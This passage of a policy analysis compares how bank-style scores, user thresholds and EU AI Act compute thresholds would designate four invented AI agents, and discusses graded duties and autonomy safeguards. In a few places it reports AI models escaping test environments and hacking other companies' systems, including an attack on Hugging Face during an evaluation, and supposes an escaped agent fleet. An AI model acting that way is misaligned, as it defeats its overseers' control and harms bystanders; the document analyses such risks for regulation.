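The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, responds most directly to the 2026 incidents. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies’ systems". Under the bill, government evaluators inside the companies would test even models that only employees would use.

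This would have helped with the Hugging Face attack only if the evaluators had also controlled how OpenAI ran its tests. The attack happened during an evaluation, the step that the SAFE AI Act would require before deployment, and requiring an evaluation does not by itself make it safe.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the Hugging Face case well, since the company was a bystander to OpenAI's test. It fits less well if a bank gives an agent far too much authority and the agent pays the wrong people. Unless the final text divides responsibility, the model's developer might have to pay for the bank's mistake.

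Another provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs they use to develop models. Such limits could extend beyond individual models to a company's whole research programme, including work on unfinished models.

Hashim and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Its July text (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. That wording avoids much of the European argument about when a model reaches the market. However, the text sets the same minimum harm as SB 53 and, like SB 53, requires the harm to come from a single incident.

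The July version also sorted developers into three tiers. The tests included 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. A spending test would identify a well-funded laboratory earlier than a revenue test, but it would still miss a company that spends little on research and runs many agents.

It is uncertain whether any of the three December bills will pass. Lau and colleagues report that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. All three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's choice of unit would matter even if Congress chose another.

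### Harm between different companies' agents

Some failures have no single source. Hacker and colleagues call these "multi-model" risks and include cases where many agents fail in parallel or several independent services fail in the same way. The danger comes from similarity, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. For example, if investment firms use models trained on similar data, their agents may all sell at once and worsen a fall in the market.

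Agents can also cause trouble by reacting to one another. Suppose two online shops each use an agent to set the price of the same rare book. Shop A has a better reputation, so its agent charges 20% more than Shop B. Shop B's agent tries to be slightly cheaper and charges 1% less than Shop A. In each round, Shop B's new price is:

1.20 × 0.99 × its old price = 1.188 × its old price

If Shop B starts at €50, its price after 20 rounds is about €1,570. Both agents have followed sensible instructions, and testing either one against a fixed price would reveal no fault. Overpriced books matter little, but a similar loop between agents that trade electricity or shares could do a great deal of harm.

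Designating both shops, or the developers of both agents, would not solve this problem if each company assessed only its own agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need information about the whole environment in which agents interact, which no single company can collect. As a start, they suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report under the AI Act. Most of that information concerns individual models and systems, so the central body would also need records of which agents deal with one another.

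## What duties follow designation, and how soon?

A bank in the lowest G-SIB bucket must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and a bank in the fourth bucket must hold 2.5%. The EU's rules for platforms and AI models have no such scale. A service that passes 45 million users takes on all the extra duties, and so does the provider of a model with systemic risk. The timing also differs widely. A bank's higher requirement can start two years after the date of the data used to set it, while a model's provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. For AI agents, official advisers and researchers have proposed safeguards that become stricter as an agent becomes more independent, though mostly without saying where each level should begin.

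### Capital that rises with the score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019) sets the percentage of extra capital for each bucket. The last column applies these percentages to a hypothetical bank.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (empty) | 530–629 | 3.5% | €35 billion |
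| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | €25 billion |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | €20 billion |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | €15 billion |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | €10 billion |

All of this must be common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, because common equity absorbs losses while the bank is still in business.

Moving into the empty top bucket raises a bank's surcharge by one percentage point, twice the increase at the other steps. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add a sixth bucket at 4.5%. The larger step may not do much to discourage JP Morgan, the bank closest to the top bucket, because the second American method already gives it a higher surcharge than its Basel bucket does.

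A bank that falls short has to agree on a recovery plan with its supervisor and, until it has carried out the plan, may pay out only part of its profits. Take a bank in the third bucket. It needs 4.5% in common equity as a minimum, another 2.5% for the buffer that applies to all banks, and its 2% surcharge, which makes 9% before any national additions. The Basel rules divide the two buffers together into four equal bands:

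| Common equity (share of risk-weighted assets) | Share of profits the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 9% | No restriction |
| 7.875% to 9% | 40% |
| 6.75% to 7.875% | 60% |
| 5.625% to 6.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.625% | 100% |

Both the duty and the penalty are graded, so a bank that narrowly misses its target faces only partial limits on paying dividends.

The other duties of a G-SIB do not rise by bucket. The FSB lists three: enough loss-absorbing capital and debt to cover the cost of a failure, a plan for winding up the group that regulators regularly review, and higher standards for managing risk and data. A bank whose score rises from 129 to 130 takes on all three, plus a 1% capital surcharge, while a bank that goes from 229 to 230 adds only half a percentage point to its surcharge. Even the most finely graded of the three regimes therefore imposes its largest increase in duties at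 designation.

### A single tier in both EU laws

The extra duties under the Digital Services Act start together, four months after the Commission notifies the company, and they also end together, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. A very large service must:

- assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them;
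- take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks;
- keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

Roblox and ChatGPT have the same duties but may need to do very different amounts of work, because each company's measures must fit the risks it finds. The law has no tiers, but the Commission and the company can still argue about how much the company must do.

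Article 55 of the AI Act imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. They must also meet the documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models. The four duties are the same for a model just over the compute threshold as for one that used a hundred times as much compute.

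The Code of Practice grades only its reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health. These deadlines depend on what happened, not on how important the model is, so nobody has to rank models in advance.

A company may also come under two regimes at once. A bank that is important both globally and in its home country holds the larger of the two buffers, not their sum. This is easy to apply because both buffers are percentages. Recital 118 of the EU's AI Act has a less exact rule for models inside very large services. If the service manages its risks under the DSA, the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be fulfilled, unless the model turns out to have significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. An agent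 that makes payments could well have such risks, since the DSA's list is mostly about content and its effects on people.

### From data to duty

In January 2027, two quite different sets of duties will start at about the same time:

| | Evidence | Decision | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks moving up in the 2025 list | Balance sheets, mostly from the end of 2024 | November 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
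| ChatGPT | Average users in the six months to March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | January 2027 |
| A model above 10^25 FLOP | Training computation | None needed | Notice due within two weeks |

The AI Act has no waiting period for the other duties of a newly released model above the threshold.

Requirements for banks can fall faster than they rise. In November 2025 the FSB announced that the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China had moved up from the second bucket to the third and Deutsche Bank had moved down from the second to the first. The Chinese bank got more than a year to meet its higher requirement. Deutsche Bank's lower requirement could take effect immediately, unless the national authorities delayed it or their own rules required more.

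Giving banks this long makes sense. A bank that had to find billions in new equity within weeks might cut its lending instead. A bank's importance also tends to change slowly, so a balance sheet from nearly two years earlier is usually still a fair guide to it. Yicai Global reported that only two of the 29 banks changed bucket in November 2026.

That timetable would be a poor guide for regulating AI agents because developers replace their models so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol in its cybersecurity test in July 2026, and by November the press was reporting results for the newer GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a company could replace the model that led to its designation before a four-month waiting period ended, and could go through half a dozen models in two years.

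The doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete, recently about 3.6 months, gives a rough idea of what each delay means:

growth during the delay = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times |
| Four months | 2.2 times |
| Two years | About 100 times |

The last figure assumes that the pace holds for two years, which is far from certain. But even at a much slower pace, a rule that followed the banks' timetable would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

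The delay does less harm if the duties attach to something that outlasts the model. OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT's search function without losing the designation or starting another four-month wait. But the yearly risk assessment might then describe a model that users no longer have. The requirement to reassess risks before launching an important feature would have to cover the new model, and a company could dispute whether a new model counts as such a feature.

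A company can switch on activity logs in days, but may need months to hire an auditor and complete a first risk assessment. The DSA gives the same four months for every duty, which is simple but seems unnecessarily slow for the easy ones.

### Duties that rise with autonomy

Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be commensurate with its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The person overseeing the system must also be able to stop it, and Article 12 requires automatic logs. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European standard on risk management would require providers to consider autonomy when they identify risks.

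Article 14 of the EU AI Act defines no levels, so a provider cannot tell from the Act how much more oversight a more autonomous agent needs. It also covers only systems classed as high-risk because of their purpose. Nannini and colleagues add that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

Official advisers want stronger requirements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for the United Nations, calls agentic AI "a governance step change". In a joint statement issued in November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommend letting lower-risk applications progress faster while requiring stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse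 deployments". They also support incident reporting and learning from near misses.

Whether an agent's actions can be undone is a useful criterion alongside its autonomy. An agent that works alone all day on a draft can do less lasting damage than one that asks for help every few minutes but sometimes deletes a database.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organizations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and that they define checkpoints where a person must approve its next action.

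Researchers have gone furthest in defining levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues distinguish five by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | The user's role |
|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work |
| 3 | Consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences |
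| 4 | Approver, who steps in only for risky or blocked actions |
| 5 | Observer, who can watch and stop the agent |

One proposal is for an outside body to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. This would be close to designation, although the certificate would set a limit instead of adding duties.

Other researchers have concentrated on the safeguards themselves. Chan and other colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposed identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. OpenAI's own researchers recommended approval for some actions and a reliable way to interrupt an agent in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). Each safeguard has a weakness that a law would need to deal with:

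| Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Approval by a person | People get used to clicking "yes" |
| Activity logs | Detailed logs contain a lot of private information |
| Agent identifiers | They help only if other services check them |
| Incident reports | The company has to notice the incident first |
| Ability to halt | Stopping halfway through a task can itself cause damage |

Approval looks like the weakest of these, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked so few dangerous commands. More fundamentally, Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act's approach to oversight fits poorly with systems that people buy to avoid having to supervise them. For highly autonomous agents, it may be better to rely on limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, which Nannini and colleagues discuss as a way to restrict an agent's privileges. For example, a payment system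 can reject anything above €500 even if the agent is mistaken and nobody is watching.

Grading agents by autonomy can also let a company end a duty by complying with it. Suppose the law requires human approval of risky actions for every agent at level 5. Once the company adds the approval step, its agent is at level 4, and the duty no longer applies. The bank rules avoid this problem because holding extra capital does not lower a bank's score, so the surcharge still applies. A regulator could avoid it for agents by rating them as they would operate without the safeguards that the law requires.

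### One step or several?

The case for several levels of duties is partly about fairness and partly about incentives. If all the duties apply at a single threshold and cost a company €10 million a year, a company just below the threshold saves that amount by staying there. If the duties were split into five levels of equal cost, staying below the next level would save only €2 million a year. The company would then have less reason to hold back a useful product or argue over a borderline measurement.

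But five steps also create five thresholds, so more companies will be close to one. American banks' scores already cluster just below the tops of their buckets, and the Federal Reserve has proposed in the Federal Register to address this by making the buckets narrower.

This works for capital because regulators can divide it as finely as they like. Many duties for agents, such as having an auditor or an emergency stop, are harder to divide because a company either meets them or doesn't. Regulators can adjust others by degree, such as how long a company keeps its logs, how often it tests an agent, or how large a payment the agent can make by itself.

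A single tier leaves less to argue about. As a small example, the DSA's annual supervision fee is the only charge that rises with a service's user numbers, and TikTok went to court over how the Commission had calculated it. But Zalando and Amazon also sued over the single threshold, so a simpler rule does not prevent litigation when a lot depends on it.

Measurement is the harder constraint, because a law with several levels needs a measure precise enough to distinguish them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, for example, spans more than three and a half doublings. If each doubling put an agent in a higher level, the interval would overlap at least four levels, and the company could reasonably argue for the lowest. A test of this kind can probably support only two or three wide levels. Levels based on permissions can be narrower, because a regulator can read a payment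 limit directly from an agent's settings.

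## Which AI agents would each design catch?

A regulator would single out different AI agents depending on whether it scored them like banks, counted their users or applied the AI Act. None of the three designs is certain to catch all four of these invented agents:

| Agent | Description | Computation used to train its model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mass-market assistant with 60 million EU users, which asks before it acts | Above 10^25 FLOP |
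| B | Business agent with 12,000 EU business customers, which works for hours in their live systems | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| C | Agent that anyone can download free, which acts online without supervision | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| D | Fleet of research agents that a developer uses internally and has not released | Above 10^25 FLOP |

### A bank-style score

Suppose a regulator scores agents in five equally weighted categories: users, unsupervised running time, write access (how many live systems an agent can change), difficulty of replacement, and links to other agents. As with banks, each category score is the agent's share of the total for all agents in the sample, in basis points. Agent A's score of 900 for users means it has 9% of the sample's users. The scores are invented.

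| Category | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Unsupervised running time | 100 | 500 | 60 | 300 |
| Write access | 100 | 400 | 50 | 20 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 400 | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| Links to other agents | 100 | 200 | 40 | 300 |
| **Score (average)** | **320** | **286** | **33** | **124** |

With the banks' cut-off of 130, the score catches A and B. Both fall in the second bucket, so they would have the same level of duties, although they have little in common. A gets more than half of its score from its users, while B gets about 2%.

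D misses the cut-off of 130 by six points. It has the most links to other agents and the second-longest running time, but nobody outside the company uses it. If the regulator left out users and averaged the other four categories, D would score 155. The only reason to use 130 for agents is that the bank rules use it, and a cut-off of 120 would catch D as well.

### How much depends on the weights

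Now suppose the regulator worries most about agents that run unsupervised. It gives running time a third of the weight and each of the other categories a sixth. B's score becomes:

(500 ÷ 3) + (30 + 400 + 300 + 200) ÷ 6 ≈ 322

B overtakes A, and the score now catches D. The next table shows the results when each category in turn gets a third of the weight.

| Category with a third of the weight | A | B | C | D |
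|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all equal) | 320 | 286 | 33 | 124 |
| Users | 417 | 243 | 28 | 103 |
| Unsupervised running time | 283 | 322 | 38 | 153 |
| Write access | 283 | 305 | 36 | 107 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 333 | 288 | 29 | 103 |
| Links to other agents | 283 | 272 | 34 | 153 |

A and B are above the cut-off in every row. When B overtakes A, neither changes bucket, so their duties stay the same. The weights matter much more for D, which goes from no extra duties to a full set. Raising the weight of running time from 20% to just 23%, with the rest shared equally, would catch D.

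No choice of weights can catch C. A weighted average cannot be higher than its largest component, and C's highest category score is 60.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for agents that operate in the physical world, recommends this kind of test. It uses equal weights by default and acknowledges that these have no empirical basis yet, so it advises researchers to try at least three sets of weights and report any changes in the ranking.

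The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes all weights, including equal ones, as "essentially value judgements". It warns that equal weights may disguise a lack of evidence about causes. Equal weights can also count the same characteristic twice. If agents that work in teams also tend to run for a long time, running time and links partly measure one characteristic, which then gets up to 40% of the weight.

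*Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains that the ratio of two weights in this kind of average shows how much of one quantity makes up for a loss of the other. With equal weights, the regulator treats 1% of all users as equivalent to 1% of all unsupervised hours. If it doubles the weight on unsupervised hours, 1% of the hours counts as much as 2% of the users. There is no obvious reason to prefer either weighting.

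Researchers have tried to use market data to improve the weights in bank scores. *CoVaR with volatility clustering, heavy tails and non-linear dependence* (2020) compares the scores with a market-based estimate of how much one bank's distress would endanger the whole system. The two differed a lot under equal weights. The best-fitting weights reduced the average difference to around 30%, but only size and interconnectedness had weights above zero.

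This shows how far weights based on data can differ from weights a committee considers reasonable. It is not a good reason to drop the other three categories, because they may overlap with size and the market estimate may itself be wrong. For agents, regulators don't have even an imperfect market estimate to compare their weights with.

### The user threshold

Of the four agents, only A has more than 45 million EU users. If the bank-style score also counts EU users, A's 9% share implies a total of about 667 million users. B's 0.3% would then be about 2 million people, mostly its customers' employees, and C would have about 330,000 users. A user threshold low enough to catch B would also catch many harmless apps, and no threshold above zero would catch D.

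Even A would have to qualify as an online platform or search engine to be designated. ChatGPT qualified as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that people can make its search function their browser's default. An assistant that only books meetings and sends emails might not qualify.

The user threshold therefore catches A, the one agent that asks for permission before it acts. Catching A makes some sense, because a small bias in its advice could influence millions of people without A taking any action. But the threshold does not measure what B can do to its customers' systems.

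### The AI Act

A's and B's models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes they have high-impact capabilities. The presumption also covers D's model if the Act applies to unreleased models, which lawyers dispute.

However, the Act classifies models, not agents. If A, B and D all run on the same model, that model gets one classification, whether it runs an assistant that asks for permission or an agent that works alone for hours. If B's maker bought the model from another company, the extra duties fall on that company, not on B's maker.

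C's model was trained with half the threshold amount of compute, so it would be caught only if the Commission designated it under Annex XIII. The best argument for designation would be C's autonomy and access to tools. The criteria on reach would help less, because they are based on registered users and people can download C without registering. C's provider could object that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

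Under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. C may be less capable than the others, as the compute threshold implies. But the threshold covers an assistant that waits for approval and excludes an agent that nobody watches, so it is a weak predictor of risks that come from how people use a model.

The table compares the results:

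| Agent | Bank-style score, equal weights | Bank-style score, more weight on running time | 45 million users | 10^25 FLOP | Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is a platform or search engine | Yes | Not needed |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed |
| C | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| D | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |

### When a low score should not cancel a high one

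An average works badly for D, whose lack of customers lowers its score even though its agents could harm people who are not customers.

The handbook suggests a geometric average when a high value should not fully make up for a low one. With five categories, the regulator multiplies the scores together and takes the fifth root:

score = (users × running time × write access × replacement × links)^(1/5)

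| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 320 | 286 | 33 | 124 |
| Geometric average | 205 | 205 | 23 | 0 |

A and B now tie, because A's low autonomy and B's small number of users reduce their scores. D's score drops to zero because a geometric average multiplies the factors and D has no users. That method suits harms that require every factor at once, but an agent can do serious damage without any users.

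A more limited version would multiply only the quantities whose effects depend on each other. An agent that can change nothing will not corrupt a database however long it runs, so this version would multiply running time by write access. The results are 200,000 for B, 10,000 for A, 6,000 for D and 3,000 for C. This clearly identifies B as the agent with the most unsupervised power over live systems, but it still ranks D below A.

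Another option is to report a range. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) calculates results under different assumptions about how much a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another. A simple version uses the ordinary average as the upper end and the lowest category score as the lower end. A's range is then 100 to 320, B's is 30 to 286 and D's is 0 to 124. These ranges overlap too much to determine who is covered, but they would show a regulator that its ranking depends on the formula.

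### What carries over from banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision scores the whole banking group, an approach that would work well for agents. Its method mostly adds up shares, so a regulator could add up the scores of a company's agents in the same way. If one developer owns both A and D, its combined score is 320 + 124 = 444, which would put the company in the fourth bucket and bring the unreleased fleet within the rules. Scoring the whole company would also stop B's maker from avoiding the rules by splitting its agent into three equal products with scores of about 95 each.

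Scoring the company doesn't help catch D if D belongs to a laboratory that sells nothing. It also does little to help catch B if B's maker supplies the software and 12,000 customers each run their own copies, unless the regulator attributes those copies to the maker.

The Committee's distinction between importance and riskiness is harder to apply to AI agents. A strict copy of the bank method would leave out running time, because autonomy affects how likely harm is. The other four categories would then average 375 for A, 233 for B, 26 for C and 80 for D, so D would be further from the cut-off than before.

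But autonomy also affects how much damage a mistake does. Suppose a faulty agent sends €500 to the wrong account every minute. The loss is €2,500 if someone notices after five minutes, but €240,000 if nobody looks for eight hours. Running time can therefore be part of even a measure of impact, as long as it is defined as how long a fault could continue before someone stops it.

The bank method also offers a different way to catch D, because it gives no credit for precautions against failure. D's score of 20 for write access gives the developer exactly that kind of credit, because it reflects only the systems that the agents have permission to change. If the regulator assumed that D's isolation had failed, as it did before the attack on Hugging Face, D would need a write-access score of only 50 to reach the cut-off:

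(0 + 300 + 50 + 0 + 300) ÷ 5 = 130

It is hard to estimate what an escaped fleet of agents could reach. If the regulator always assumed the worst, nearly all capable agents would score high for access, and the category would no longer distinguish between them. So the regulator would need to test which systems the agents can break into.

The five invented categories also fail to measure whether anyone can undo the damage. Irreversibility is one of four dimensions of systemic risk that Hacker and colleagues identify, along with the scale of the harm, collective harm that goes beyond individual losses, and complexity that lets failures spread. The users category partly measures scale, and the links category partly measures complexity. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models already lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk.

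### Shares, fixed totals and growth

Because the scores are shares of the sample totals, they would not show growth common to all agents. Regulators could correct this by dividing by the first year's totals every year, much as the second American method does for banks.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 320 | 286 | 33 | 124 |
| After every amount doubles | 640 | 572 | 66 | 248 |
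| After every amount doubles again | 1,280 | 1,144 | 132 | 496 |

With fixed totals, growth of 5% brings D above 130, and two doublings bring in C. Including them may be right if the possible damage has grown as much as the amounts. But if the list soon includes almost every agent, it no longer identifies the few that matter most, and small developers would take on duties meant for large ones.

American banks have the same problem in a milder form. The Federal Reserve, which considers systemic risk "inherently a relative concept", has proposed adjusting its fixed coefficients for economic growth. If it had done so since 2015, they would have fallen by 39.4% by 2025, according to *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an analysis published by Risk.net.

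If the regulator adjusts agents' totals for growth in agent use, the totals become shares again and hide that growth. Adjusting for the size of the economy instead would avoid this. The economy grows far more slowly than agent use in this example, so scores would still rise quickly, and the regulator would have to decide openly whether to raise the cut-off.

It would also have to decide often. EconoTimes reports that some fixed-dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's regulations have not changed in four decades, and that the Fed is working on a separate plan to adjust such thresholds every five years. If the use of agents doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold between adjustments on that schedule.

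### A separate trigger for extreme values

A regulator could also designate any agent with an extreme value in one category, whatever its average. American bank regulation has rules of this type. In the framework the Federal Reserve describes, the second-strictest set of standards applies to large banking groups with at least $700 billion in assets or at least $75 billion in cross-border activity, so a group with much less than $700 billion in assets can come under those standards because of its cross-border activity alone.

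A trigger of 300 in any category would catch agents A, B and D, but not C. D would meet it in two categories, running time and links. The result depends heavily on the exact number, because a trigger of 301 would miss D.

A trigger also catches harmless agents. Imagine a fifth agent that runs weather simulations for weeks without supervision. It scores 350 for running time, 10 each for replacement and links, and zero for users and write access. Its average is only 74, but a trigger of 300 would catch it because of its running time.

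The regulator could require a second condition, such as at least 100 for either write access or links, which D would meet and the weather agent would not. But it is easy to write a rule that gives the desired answers for five invented agents, so the regulator would have to test the rule on real agents that it had not used to design it. Otherwise, the rule could become a list of special cases that misses the next unusual agent.

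### Judgment and the agents nobody can count

D would be a fairly easy case for supervisory judgment under the bank rules. It is just below the cut-off, the decision would change its duties, and its developer has detailed records of what the fleet does. But under the Basel principles, supervisors would have to ignore evidence that its agents often try to leave their test environment, because this evidence mainly concerns the likelihood of harm. A rule for agents should let supervisors consider such evidence, at least until other rules require developers to control that risk.

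C is harder because the data may be wrong. People run it on their own computers and don't have to tell anyone. If the regulator can see only a quarter of C's activity in every category, C's true score is about 130, not the measured 33. The regulator could use judgment to correct for this only if it had other evidence, such as records from the websites where C acts.

Regulators could also use their judgment to reduce duties. The developer of agent A might ask for an exemption because the agent seeks approval before it acts, but this safeguard is too weak to justify one.

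### Combining the designs

Several combinations would catch A, B and D:

| Combined design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 130, or 300 in any category | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| At least 45 million users, 10,000 business customers or 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same three thresholds, then a score of at least 130 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One score for each company, if A and D have the same developer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

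The second row assumes that a new law clearly covers unreleased models and that its user threshold applies to agents of any kind. This design needs the least data, because a company can check all three numbers itself. But it doesn't measure autonomy, so it gives no reason to treat B more strictly than A.

In the third row, the three thresholds determine which companies have to report data for the full score. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council selected companies for closer study in a similar way under its 2012 guidance. Most companies avoid the reporting, but D passes the first step because of its computation and then drops out because it scores only 124. A second test can only shorten the list, so to keep D on it, the regulator would have to use the second step to decide how strict the duties should be, not whether they apply.

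The order of the tests also matters. The American bank rules use an equal-weight score first and calculate a second score only for the banks selected. A regulator that did the same for agents would exclude D at the first step, so it would never calculate D's second score, even if that score were designed to measure autonomy.

A regulator could also publish each agent's category scores along with the decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying the same standards to very different agents can create unnecessary barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others. The regulator could use the scores to focus on A's influence on its users, B's permissions and D's isolation, even if all three were in the same bucket.

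None of the four combinations catches C. To catch it, the regulator would need a power to designate individual agents, like the one in Annex XIII, and a way to find out how widely people use software they run themselves. Designating C would achieve less than designating the others, because its provider may be unable to monitor or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Some duties would therefore have to apply to the people and companies that run it.
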